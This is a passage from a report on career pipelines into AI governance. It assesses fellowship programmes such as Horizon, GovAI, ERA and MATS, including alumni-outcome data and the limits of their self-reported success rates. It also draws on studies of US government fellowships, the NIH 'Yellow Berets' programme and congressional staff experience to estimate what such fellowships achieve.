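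The governance figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. The 2025 count found about 500 full-time equivalents doing non-technical work in AI safety organisations. If those organisations grew by 30 per cent a year, they would add about 150 posts a year. If 500 people finished a governance fellowship each year and 80 per cent stayed in the field (a rough estimate for fellowships in general), 400 people would be looking for those 150 posts and any that became vacant.

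Several things could explain the gap. Many fellows go to agencies, companies and universities that the count left out, and some already have a job in the field. One of the 2026 IAPS fellows works on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute, and another, an Australian official, helped set up his country's equivalent. Some people also do more than one fellowship, so 500 completions would mean fewer than 500 people. The guess about graduates and the count of workers could also be wrong. But if they are even roughly right, the specialist organisations can't hire everyone who completes a fellowship, and much of the fellowships' benefit depends on whether governments and companies hire the rest.

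### Who is missing

Experienced professionals find it hard to move into AI safety. In one set of interviews, thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and policy described it as the most complicated career change they had ever made. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that tested how well applicants knew the AI safety community, such as whether they had attended its events or taken part in its programmes.

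A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, reported that several people had said former government employees were too rigid for AI work, although governance employers told MATS that government experience was what they lacked most. The complaint was about AI safety in general, so governance teams may think differently. The interviews may also overstate the problem, because most of the career changers interviewed volunteered after reading an earlier article on the subject, and people who had moved easily had less reason to do so.

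Fellowships do admit experienced people. Ten of the 28 IAPS fellows are senior fellows, including a former deputy assistant secretary of the US Army, and GovAI sometimes adjusts its terms for senior candidates. Horizon added a senior level for its 2027 cohort. *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (La Follette School of Public Affairs, 2026) describes a virtual programme that Horizon runs from September to May for people who need money and contacts while they change careers. According to Opportunity Desk, Horizon was also recruiting technical and policy specialists in July 2026 to work on AI security in executive-branch offices as soon as possible. A 45-year-old engineer therefore has more routes into policy than a few years ago, but she may still be unable to support a family on £12,000 for three months with no job at the end.

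Citizenship and location rules also exclude some applicants. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays $21,000 for three months in Washington but accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States. For its 2025 cohort, Horizon accepted US citizens, green card holders and foreign students on a scheme that lets them work temporarily after their studies, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* Some of these limits reflect the nationality rules for government posts.

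People outside the United States, Britain and the EU have the fewest options. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected that discussions of "talent" usually mean people in those places, and that the few programmes open to everyone are for technical work. GovAI's London fellowships are an exception, since they cover governance and GovAI can sponsor visas. But none of the 28 IAPS biographies mentions a current employer or university in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

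A Kenyan official who wanted to learn how to judge a developer's safety report could apply to GovAI in London, but not to its Washington fellowship, and neither Horizon nor Talos is set up to place people in Kenyan ministries. If she went to London, her visa would last three months. She would then return to a country where few people could supervise her or offer her the next job. Kenya might gain more from one such official than Britain would from another fellow, but a fellowship's staff would hardly notice that gain if they measured success by how many alumni join well-known AI safety organisations.

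### Where 647 fellows went

To find out where fellows go, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in any of nine fellowships. Of these, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. The rates for the larger programmes and for IAPS were as follows.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
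| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

One in five alumni of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, went on to a further fellowship, about twice the average. Clay found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI, in either direction, and no other pair of programmes in his data had more. He also counted nine between GovAI and IAPS and seven between GovAI and Talos. These counts are rough. Only four of his 12 IAPS profiles show any other fellowship, so either some of the nine moves between GovAI and IAPS come from profiles outside his IAPS list, or he counted moves differently from fellowships.

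Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows go on to another fellowship. Others compared this to a student doing several internships, and pointed out that some people need six months to change careers and others need three. Someone who moves from a research project at ERA to a placement through Talos is probably learning something new, but someone who does three research fellowships in a row may just be unable to find a job. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher with a doctorate who had already completed two technical fellowships. His ERA project was about AI and authoritarianism, so he may have been changing direction, but he also took a place that could have gone to someone with no experience.

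However, only 12.4 per cent of fellows had done an earlier fellowship, which suggests that these programmes mainly recruit people from outside the existing pool of fellows.

Clay also estimated that about 80 per cent of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide which jobs counted, and he regards it as rough. Around 30 people worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. The estimate doesn't include a figure for government, which would be more relevant to this report.

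LinkedIn profiles probably make the share look too high. Clay could find only people who mentioned their fellowship, and he thinks these are between a third and a half of all alumni. People who now work in AI safety have good reason to list a GovAI fellowship, while someone who has gone back to corporate law may have deleted it or never added it. A few people who are now senior in the field may also leave it out to get fewer messages from strangers, but alumni who omit it because they left the field probably outnumber them.

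The alumni Clay didn't find could change the result a lot. If he found half of all alumni and only 40 per cent of the others stayed, the true share would be 60 per cent. If he found a third, it would be about 53 per cent. The dataset also includes people who were still on their fellowships when he collected it. They couldn't yet have left the field or gone on to another programme after their fellowship, so the figure of 11.1 per cent for later fellowships is probably a little low.

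*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also describes the 80 per cent figure as doubtful for fellowships in general. It says the true share is unlikely to be much higher and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

### What the programmes report

Horizon's published results have changed over time. Before the end of January 2025, Founders Pledge reported that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows and that all those who had finished had stayed in policy and public service. In mid-2025, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* again put the figure at 100 per cent, but included alumni who had gone on to graduate programmes. The notice for the 2027 cohort says that over 90 per cent "transitioned to full-time roles in policy and government".

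The apparent decline may be only a change of definition. A fellow who left a Senate committee to take a law degree would count as a success in the 2025 figure but not in the later one. Small numbers could also explain it. If every fellow from the start had a 90 per cent chance of staying, and only 20 had finished when Horizon first reported its results, the chance that all 20 stayed would be about 12 per cent.

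None of these figures shows how many people stayed in policy work for a given period. A fellow who took a full-time policy job in September and left for a software company the following spring would still count as having "transitioned" to policy. Horizon would give a clearer picture by reporting how many people in each cohort were in government, think tanks and elsewhere two years after they finished.

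As well as citing Horizon's numbers, Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy circles. All the fellows felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue in it. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors, largely because of its success in finding good placements, but sensibly considered it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The interviews support the recommendation, but they are weaker evidence about careers, because people who have just had a well-paid year in the Senate are likely to speak well of the organisation that arranged it.

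ERA's *Alumni outcomes* relies mostly on examples. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and lists 27 of them with their employers, including three at the UK AI Security Institute and four at GovAI. One of those four, Claire Dennis, has since moved to Microsoft, according to a longer profile on the same page. The error is minor, but it shows how quickly such lists go out of date. ERA also chose which fellows to feature, so the 27 can't represent the others.

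In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered its survey, perhaps a quarter of the total, since MATS has reported 446 alumni elsewhere. In the data it published for 106 of the respondents, about 95 per cent were at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent were at a "frontier lab", meaning one of the leading AI companies. At least three-quarters must therefore count as both, and in one cohort everybody was at a frontier lab and 94 per cent were at a safety organisation. Hardly anyone has two such jobs, so the categories can't mean what they appear to mean. MATS's own summary of the same data doesn't match either, as it gives a range of 50 to over 80 per cent for work at safety organisations. An older MATS figure, that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, is probably a better guide.

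The survey also asked what had helped. Thirty-two people said MATS had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections and 21 that a mentor had given them a reference. MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, although skills came first in its table. If respondents could choose several answers, the conclusion and the table are largely compatible, because skills were the most common single benefit but most of the others concerned connections or credentials.

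A fellowship may make people better at judging safety reports, which gives AI governance a skill it didn't have, or it may mainly help employers recognise people who were already good at it. Better matching is still useful, but a four-week trial might provide it for less money.

MATS says that alumni who reply tend to be the engaged and successful ones, and suggests treating their answers as an upper limit on its impact. The same caution applies to the scores Pivotal's fellows give it, which average 8.8 out of 10 for quality. Pivotal points out that satisfaction scores are easy to game and don't measure the impact of the research.

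### Why these records can't show a fellowship's effect

To know what a fellowship achieves, someone would have to estimate its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened to the fellows and what would have happened to them without it:

effect on staying in the field = share of fellows who stay − share of the same people who would have stayed without the fellowship

The programmes publish an estimate of the share of fellows who go into policy jobs, but they cannot observe the share who would have done so anyway. Suppose 32 fellows go into policy jobs from a cohort of 35, the size of Horizon's in 2026. If 28 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship added four people. If only ten would have, it added 22, more than five times as many. Horizon could truthfully report "over 90 per cent" in both cases.

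Many fellows would probably have stayed in the field anyway, since the programmes choose capable and committed people. GovAI asks for "a serious interest" in a career in AI governance. The official who joined IAPS from the UK AI Security Institute was already in the field. If he is still in it in two years, he will count as an alumnus who stayed, even if the fellowship had no effect.

A very high retention rate can be a bad sign. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that fellowships that accept people less committed to AI safety may keep fewer of them but have more scope to change what they do. If 40 of 100 people who had planned careers in consumer software went into AI policy after a programme, its retention rate would be lower than Horizon's, but it might well have done more good.

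Fellows' own opinions help a little in judging whether a fellowship affected their careers. An ERA alumnus from 2023 wrote that "it's highly likely" they wouldn't have their current job without the fellowship. That may be right, and fellows do know things that no dataset contains, such as whether they had another offer. But without it, they might have found a different job in the field, perhaps a better one, and they have no way of knowing. ERA is also unlikely to feature people who say the fellowship made no difference.

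Adding up the programmes' results would compound the problem by counting some people more than once. Someone who has done ERA, GovAI and IAPS and then joins a regulator appears as a success in three sets of records, but the field has gained at most one new official, and possibly none if the regulator would otherwise have hired somebody just as good.

The programmes already have the names of people who narrowly missed a place, and could trace them and compare them with the fellows. Even without doing so, a programme could publish how many of its fellows already worked in AI governance when they applied, and how many held another offer. Those fellows would probably have been in the field anyway, so the numbers would at least limit how much credit the programme could claim.

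## Do fellowships change careers? Fellows compared with finalists

The careers of finalists who narrowly missed a fellowship give some idea of what fellows would have done without it, because both groups were motivated enough to apply and passed most of the selection. Alumni figures, such as Clay's rough estimate that 80 per cent stayed in the field, lack this comparison group.

### Four routes into American government

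*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) makes one such comparison for government jobs, using four US programmes: Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which the Trump administration has since closed. Fellows work alongside career civil servants for one or two years, and in some programmes the agency can then hire them directly.

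The study covers 17 cohorts and 2,141 people. The finalists reached the last stage of selection but did not get an offer or a placement, depending on the programme. The job histories come from a company that compiles public career profiles, and cover the ten years before each person applied and up to nine years after.

In the year after the fellowship ended, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a federal, state or local government job. The gap then narrowed but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began. Linos and colleagues found no evidence that fellows were more likely to be employed or less likely to be in graduate school, so the programmes seem to have drawn people into government who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

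Finalists were 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector. Some of those in academia worked for state universities, so the gap in public service, broadly defined, may be smaller than the gap in government jobs.

Fifty-seven per cent of finalists also worked in government at some point in the years after the fellowship period, having entered by another route. This is compatible with a 30-point gap, because the 57 per cent includes anyone who ever held a government job, while the gap is the difference between the two groups in a single year. A finalist who spent only her fifth year at a city agency is in the 57 per cent but counts as outside government in every other year. A fellowship might have led finalists like her to enter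 government sooner or stay longer.

In a cohort of 35, the size of Horizon's in 2026, an effect of 30 percentage points would mean ten or eleven more people working in government the following year. If 32 of the 35 were in government then, about 21 would have been there without the fellowship.

### How the estimate works

If fellows were already more likely than finalists to work in government before they applied, comparing the two groups only afterwards would overstate the programme's effect. Linos and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed.

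Suppose 20 per cent of each group worked in government before applying. Afterwards, 70 per cent of fellows and 40 per cent of finalists do. Then

effect = (70 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 30 percentage points

The finalists' rise of 20 points estimates how much the fellows' share would have risen without the fellowship, as people finish their degrees and find work. If 30 per cent of the fellows had worked in government beforehand, the same final shares would give an effect of only 20 points, because ten points of the gap between the groups would have existed already.

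In the journal version, Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025) call the design "staggered" because cohorts started in different years. The method assumes that without the fellowship the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Similar career histories make this more believable but can't prove it.

### Were the fellows simply stronger candidates?

Difference-in-differences removes an advantage that already affected people's jobs before they applied, but not one that first mattered when they went looking for work. For example, two graduate students with equally empty employment records may perform very differently in an interview.

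The Presidential Management Fellows Program shows how such a difference could arise. In 2024 it chose 825 finalists from more than 7,000 applications, according to Georgetown University. This selectivity helps the comparison, but finalists then had to apply for placements in agencies (ASU News, 2024). Agencies could pick the candidates they liked best, and finalists could decide how hard to look. Someone who accepted a consulting job in April may have ended up in the comparison group as a finalist without a placement.

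This could change the estimated effect considerably. If a fifth of the finalists in the illustration above had already chosen other careers and none of them works in government, half of the remaining finalists must work there to bring the overall share to 40 per cent. If the remaining finalists are the right comparison group for the fellows, the effect is 20 percentage points, not 30.

Greater ability is a less convincing explanation than a change of mind, because strong candidates also get better offers from outside government. The finalists evidently had little trouble finding work.

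### Are the career profiles complete?

Revelio Labs, which supplied the profiles, warns that raw online data over-represents office workers and people in big cities. Coverage also varies by subject. *Sampling Bias in LinkedIn* found profiles in 2015 for 40 per cent of 1,989 science and technology graduates of one American public university, with shares ranging from 30 per cent for biochemists to 51 per cent for information scientists.

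Gaps like these would distort the result only if they affected fellows and finalists differently. If finalists' profiles had been much less complete, fellows would have appeared more likely to have a job of any kind, but they did not.

Out-of-date profiles are harder to rule out. Someone who left an agency after six years and never updated her profile still appears to work there. More fellows than finalists had government jobs to leave, so this error would probably make the effect seem to last longer than it did. Researchers could check the federal jobs against payroll records.

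### Training or an easier way in?

Linos and colleagues say their study can't identify why fellows were more likely to stay. If the training made the difference, a government should pay for more of it. If fellows mainly benefited from a quick route into a job, simplifying ordinary hiring might achieve as much for less money.

In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos favoured the second explanation. She said that plenty of people apply, so the problem is access rather than motivation. Federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector. A fellowship lets people apply once for many posts, gives them a group of peers and carries some prestige.

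The design of Govern for America, one of the four programmes, fits this reading. It helps fellows get hired into full-time government jobs with a minimum commitment of two years. A government supervisor manages their daily work, and much of the fellowship's training takes place outside working hours. The fellowship therefore consists mostly of the job itself, and a finalist who got the same job through ordinary hiring might have stayed just as long.

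Teach For America, which recruits graduates to teach for two years in low-income communities, allows a cleaner comparison. In 2007 it began ranking applicants by a single interview score. Interviewers didn't know where the cut-off would fall, so people just above it should closely resemble people just below it. Comparing these two groups is called a regression discontinuity design.

Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, surveyed applicants from that year. Staff reviewed borderline cases again and some successful applicants declined, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of serving by only about 36 percentage points. To account for this, Dobbie and Fryer divided the change in each outcome at the cut-off by the change in the share who served. For example, if the share working in schools rose by 13 points at the cut-off, the effect of serving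 would be about 13 ÷ 0.36, or 36 points. They estimated the actual effect at 36.5 points one year after service ended.

Only 31 per cent of applicants answered the survey, though the response rate was similar just above and just below the cut-off. The result makes it harder to attribute the 30-point gap in the government study to selection alone. But it leaves the same uncertainty about causes, because the participants had already spent two years as teachers.

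*Tutor to Teacher Pipeline Brief* (2025) compares people on either side of the cut-off for Ignite, Teach For America's tutoring fellowship. It reports that tutoring raised later applications to teach by 22 points among men, more than double the effect among women. Ignite tutors still had to apply to join the teaching programme, so easier hiring alone wouldn't explain the increase. Trying the work apparently made some people want to do it, though applying doesn't mean they went on to a career in teaching.

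### The "Yellow Berets"

An older programme can be used to test whether a short early post shapes a whole career. From 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, offered young doctors two or three years in a supervised research post. The post counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War many applied to avoid the draft, and alumni later called themselves the "Yellow Berets". By one anecdotal estimate, close to 80 per cent of eligible medical graduates applied in 1971, up from about 20 per cent in 1963. Many applicants had no particular plan to become researchers, whereas people who apply for an AI governance fellowship usually already want to enter the field.

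*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 joined the programme and 1,146 did not. The comparison became possible in 2015, when an archivist found boxes of unsuccessful applicants' index cards that had been thought lost.

Azoulay and colleagues used weighting rather than difference-in-differences. They estimated each man's chance of joining from his medical school, intended hospital, degrees, honours and publications, then gave more weight to people whose outcome was unlikely. If 100 applicants each had an 80 per cent chance of joining, about 80 would join, and each would count as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 people. The 20 or so who didn't join would each count as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Both groups would then stand for 100 people, so strong applicants would carry equal weight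 in each. For research output, they also adjusted for people who left research early.

| Outcome | Joined | Did not join | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | 17 points |
| First job after training was academic | 76% | 57% | 11 points |
| Average number of publications | 77.8 | 37.3 | 64% more |
| Reached the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | 1.77 times the odds |

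The "elite" are men who won a Nobel Prize or one of a few other top honours. Weighting shrank the estimated effects on research output by a quarter to a half, so a raw comparison can substantially overstate the effects even when everyone in it reached the interview.

The paper's abstract describes participants as twice as likely to choose research, but the doubling is in the odds. If 46 per cent would have chosen research anyway, an extra 17 points raises the share to 63 per cent, about 1.4 times as many. That is still a large effect for two or three years' training, and it was about as large in the men's last jobs as in their first.

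Weighting can correct only for what the records contain, and interviewers may have noticed promise that was not recorded on the index cards. Azoulay and colleagues accept that this could explain some of their results but doubt it explains most of them, partly because the selectors recalled how hard it was to choose. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed his literature degree had won him his place because his interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. The effect was also at least as large among the 1,837 applicants with no publications, about whom interviewers had less information.

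This study gives more support to training as an explanation than the government study does. Many of the men who did not join received research training elsewhere, and those who joined spent only about six months longer in training overall, so the estimate mostly compares training at the NIH with training elsewhere. Participants also published more work linking laboratory findings to patients, a style of research the NIH encouraged. Men who stayed for three years published 106 per cent more than those who never joined, and those who stayed for two published 49 per cent more, though laboratories may have kept the most promising men for longer.

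Participants also mentored more researchers who later won a major type of NIH grant, an average of 0.76 each, compared with 0.21 for each man who did not join, before any adjustment. If good first posts in AI governance had even part of that effect, they would eventually ease the field's shortage of people who can train beginners.

### What carries over to AI governance

None of the four government programmes was about AI. The AI governance fellowship most like them is probably a year's placement through Horizon, but Horizon pays its fellows itself, so they have to find a new job when the money ends. A Govern for America fellow is already on the agency's payroll. If people stay in government mainly because they can keep their jobs, Horizon's effect will be smaller than 30 points.

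Research fellowships resemble the NIH programme even less. GovAI's fellowship lasts twelve weeks in London and involves no government post, while the NIH offered far more training over two or three years, in a place with an extraordinary concentration of talent. The NIH study shows that early training can redirect careers, but it gives no good estimate of the effect of one summer.

Technical people can also earn much more outside government, which could make a fellowship's effect larger or smaller. Suppose equal shares of fellows and finalists worked in government before applying. AI companies then hire nearly all the finalists, and a year later 10 per cent of them work in government. If 45 per cent of the fellows do, the effect is 35 percentage points, even though most fellows have left. If the companies hire the fellows too and only 20 per cent remain in government, the effect is 10 points.

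Better pay elsewhere doesn't always keep people out of government. *Who Enters the Public Sector?* (von Bismarck-Osten, 2026) found that in Britain, graduates of top universities increasingly started work in the public sector, even as its pay fell well behind. But those graduates had studied many different subjects, and a first job is weak evidence of how long they stayed.

The closest large equivalent for technical recruits is CyberCorps, which the US government has expanded to cover AI and renamed CyberAICorps. It pays for up to three years of a cybersecurity degree, and graduates must then work for a government or another approved employer for as long as the scholarship lasted, or repay it. NSF's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026) gives a placement rate of 95.3 per cent and average pay of $84,587 for recent graduates. The AI companies on Hannay's job board typically advertised salaries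 starting at $210,000.

Graduates who owe the government three years' tuition have a strong reason to take a government job, so the placement rate can't show whether their careers changed for good. Among 184 graduates who had recently completed their service, 38 per cent had left their first post within two years and 22 per cent had stayed for at least three. Some of those who left may have moved to another agency. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the programme's surveys had response rates of 32 to 50 per cent and couldn't reliably show how long people stayed. The evaluation relied on surveys, interviews and site visits, which don't show how many scholars would have joined the government without the money.

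CyberCorps also shows how much any route into government depends on agencies' willingness to hire. Defense One (2025) reported that recruits began receiving notices cancelling their job offers in February 2025, and that many feared their scholarships would turn into debt.

AI fellowships have published nothing comparable to the government study. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 programmes, including Horizon, Talos, ERA and MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants. She proposes using old application scores to identify people just above and below each programme's cut-off, then checking public profiles to compare how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the scores.

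Small cohorts are the main difficulty. A simple comparison of 40 fellows with 40 applicants who narrowly missed selection would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between outcome rates of 70 and 40 per cent. Detecting a difference between 70 and 60 per cent just as reliably would take about 350 people in each group, and that many fellows would fill ten cohorts the size of Horizon's in 2026. A design that relies on people close to the cut-off needs even more people, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes.

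Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his programme mainly aims to get people into the field faster, and that waiting 6 to 18 months for results is a serious drawback when advanced AI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a study of past applicants would avoid that wait and could measure how quickly people found their first job. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, objected that the best three people in a class of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a study of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. That is plausible if success means getting a job, but a fellowship might still change what a brilliant applicant works on.

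Even a perfect comparison of fellows with finalists wouldn't show whether employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters suggests finding out by asking hiring managers who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied.

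## Does experience improve policy work?

The case for building up experienced staff depends on their doing better work than new staff. Much of the evidence comes from the US Congress, which publishes its payroll and the outcome of every bill, so researchers can check whether lawmakers with more experienced aides get more done.

### Experienced aides in the House

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) matched staff records from 1994 to 2013 with a score for each member of the House of Representatives. The score reflects how many bills a member introduced in a two-year Congress, how far each one got and how significant it was. The average member scores 1, and an extra point is roughly equivalent to getting one more major bill passed into law.

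The average office had nearly six legislative staff with about 12 years in Congress between them, or roughly two years each. Crosson and colleagues mostly compared each Representative with herself in other terms, to separate the effect of the staff from the member's own talent. They estimate that a member who scored 0.90 when her longest-serving aide had four years in Congress would score about 1.07 when that aide had nine.

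| Five more years of experience for | Members | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| All legislative staff combined | All | 3%, not statistically significant |
| All legislative staff combined | First-term members | 11% |
| All legislative staff combined | Committee chairs | 14% |
| The longest-serving legislative aide | All | 17% |
| The longest-serving legislative aide | Members who don't chair a committee | 14% |
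| The longest-serving legislative aide | Committee chairs | 36% |

The average member therefore gained little from a more experienced staff overall but did gain from having one very experienced aide. Six aides with two years each have as much combined experience as one aide with 12, but only the aide with 12 years has seen bills succeed and fail in six Congresses. Members who employed more legislative staff, or spent more on them, were no more effective.

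These estimates are uncertain. The 17 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 29 per cent, and only about 160 of the 3,391 observations behind the main analysis concern committee chairs. Comparing members with themselves does not fully answer the objection that keen lawmakers hire veterans, although Crosson and colleagues say it does. A member who becomes more ambitious in her fourth term may hire a veteran that year and would have passed more bills anyway. The evidence for first-term members is weaker still because it compares different people. A badly drafted AI law also raises the score as much as a good one of similar significance.

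If the benefit does come from one long-serving aide, an office that hires beginners needs at least one of them to stay. If it hires three graduates and each has an 80 per cent chance of staying each year, the chance that at least one is still there after five years is about 70 per cent. With a yearly chance of 50 per cent, that chance drops to 9 per cent.

In the Senate too, the value of experience seems to depend on seniority. Ommundsen (2023), in *The Institution's Knowledge*, found that Senate committees were more productive when their high-ranking staff had more experience, but less productive when their lower-ranking staff did. Experience may not make junior staff worse; the ablest may win promotion or leave, so that those who stay in junior posts for many years are less able on average. Either way, the result gives committees little reason to require long experience for junior posts.

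### Good staff or experienced staff?

An office may do well because it has good people rather than experienced ones. Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, tried to measure how much individual aides contribute, using House records from 2016 to 2022. They relied on about 2,800 aides who moved between offices. If an aide leaves one office for another, and the old office then produces fewer bills while the new one produces more, the aide was probably productive. Their basic model is

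bills = sum of each aide's contribution + office's contribution + effect of that quarter + error

The office's contribution includes the Representative's. Kao and Ji then compared offices that produced more bills than the median with those that produced fewer:

staff share = difference in staff contributions ÷ difference in bills

Whom an office hires matters a good deal. Better staff accounted for about 40 per cent of the difference in the number of bills backed by productive offices and by others, though the estimate ranged from 37 to 49 per cent depending on the method. If productive offices backed 20 bills a quarter and the others 10, for example, better staff would account for about four of the ten extra bills.

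Kao and Ji found no detectable benefit from an aide's years of experience. But representatives improved with time, and those who had served ten full terms were about twice as effective as newcomers. The more productive aides had shorter careers in Congress, which fits the common worry that the best aides leave for lobbying and other jobs. The average aide earned just under $45,000 a year and stayed for just over two years.

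This seems to contradict the benefit Crosson and colleagues found from a long-serving aide, but the two studies measured different things. Kao and Ji mainly counted bills introduced, while Crosson and colleagues used a score that also counts bills' progress. A bright 24-year-old may draft a bill as well as a veteran but not know how to get it through committee. And if the best aides leave early, a simple comparison of veterans with newcomers will understate how much individual aides learn on the job. Or experience may make little difference for most aides. Failing to detect a benefit doesn't prove there is none, but it should lower confidence that the benefit is large.

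The *Congressional Capacity Brief* reports that staff who have worked in Congress longer know measurably more about its procedures and about policy. But even an aide who understands the rules perfectly will help produce few laws if the member they work for has no influence over the relevant committee.

Promotion can also take good people away from the work they do well. Kao and Ji estimated that an aide in a legislative job contributed three to four times as much to the office's bills as the same person would in a typical other job. As chief of staff, with an office to run, that person would contribute only about 0.3 times as much. Similarly, an AI regulator that promotes its best reviewer of safety reports to head of unit may gain a capable manager but get worse reviews.

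### Years on a CV

Employers usually have to judge experience that applicants gained elsewhere, but such experience is a poor guide to how well they will perform. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers. In the 44 samples that covered job performance (11,785 people), the correlation between earlier experience and performance was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with performance in training was 0.11, and experience did not predict whether people would leave.

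A correlation of 0.06 is so small that, if an employer picked two of its recruits at random, the one with more previous experience would be the better worker only about 52 per cent of the time. The correlation was barely higher, at 0.07, for relevant experience in similar tasks, jobs or occupations. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a new job, which might matter to an office with urgent work, but few studies looked at this.

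These figures may understate the value of experience. Employers tend to hire inexperienced applicants only when something else about them is impressive. The inexperienced people they hire may therefore be unusually able, which would hide some of the benefit of experience.

Van Iddekinge and his co-authors offered two explanations in an article for the LSE Business Review. Employers typically count how long someone did a job, not how well they did it. Also, what people learn in one organisation may not work in another with different methods and values, even if the job title is the same. Earlier research had found a moderate relationship between performance and time spent in the *current* job or organisation.

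This helps reconcile the research on hiring with the congressional studies, which count years inside one institution. An aide who moves from one Representative to another changes employers but still works with the same House committees and rules. Kao and Ji found that aides affected their new office's output in the quarter they arrived, which suggests that they brought much of what made them useful with them. An engineer who moves from an AI company to a regulator lacks this familiarity with the institution.

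The two findings are also closer in size than they look. In the House data, the experience of the longest-serving aide had a standard deviation of about 2.9 years across offices. By Crosson and colleagues' estimate, 2.9 more years would raise a member's score by about 0.1. Scores vary so widely that this is only 0.06 of a standard deviation, about the same as the correlation in the meta-analysis. The comparison is rough because one figure describes a whole office and the other a single worker, and a small improvement in an office's output may still be a lot for one aide to bring about. But neither study suggests that a few more years of experience reliably turn an ordinary analyst into an excellent one.

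This gives employers in AI governance a reason to keep good people longer and to be less strict about experience when recruiting. A think tank that demands five years of policy work will reject some applicants who would have done well. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors recommend structured interviews, reasoning tests and tests of how an applicant would handle a realistic situation. GovAI's paid work tests are similar in spirit. The case for relaxing the experience requirement is weaker when a job depends on knowing a particular institution, as when a committee hires someone to steer an AI bill through Congress.

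### What predicts a good fellow

MATS has studied which applicants its mentors later rated highly, but the results provide very little evidence about early-career hiring because the analysis doesn't use age, years of work or career stage. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers 179 fellows in three cohorts. It uses features such as education, a coding test and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for publications, independence and motivation. Education is a poor substitute for age or experience, since a 27-year-old and a 50-year-old may both have doctorates.

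The features explained 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34 per cent in the next and 26 per cent in the last. MATS summarises this as less than 25 per cent in every cohort, which contradicts two of the three figures. Even that summary may overstate how well the application form predicts ratings, because a regression with many features and few people explains some variation by chance. The middle cohort had roughly nine features and 67 people, and a regression of that size would explain about 14 per cent of the variation on average even if none of the features were related to the ratings.

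In its project overview, MATS (2026) reports that the coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. This is limited evidence against the test because MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected. If everyone admitted codes reasonably well, the remaining differences in coding skill may not matter much. The ratings are also crude. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but the four scores mostly rose and fell together, perhaps because each mentor formed one general impression of each fellow.

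Publications are a more objective outcome. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that, in two cohorts, an applicant's publication record was the strongest predictor of whether they published after the program. This favours people who have already done research, but publishing papers is a small part of most policy jobs.

The analysis of ratings doesn't separate policy fellows from the rest, and most MATS fellows do technical research. MATS could add years of work experience from the CVs it already holds and repeat the analysis for its policy and technical governance tracks. Those tracks are small, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts.

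### Juniors who work with AI

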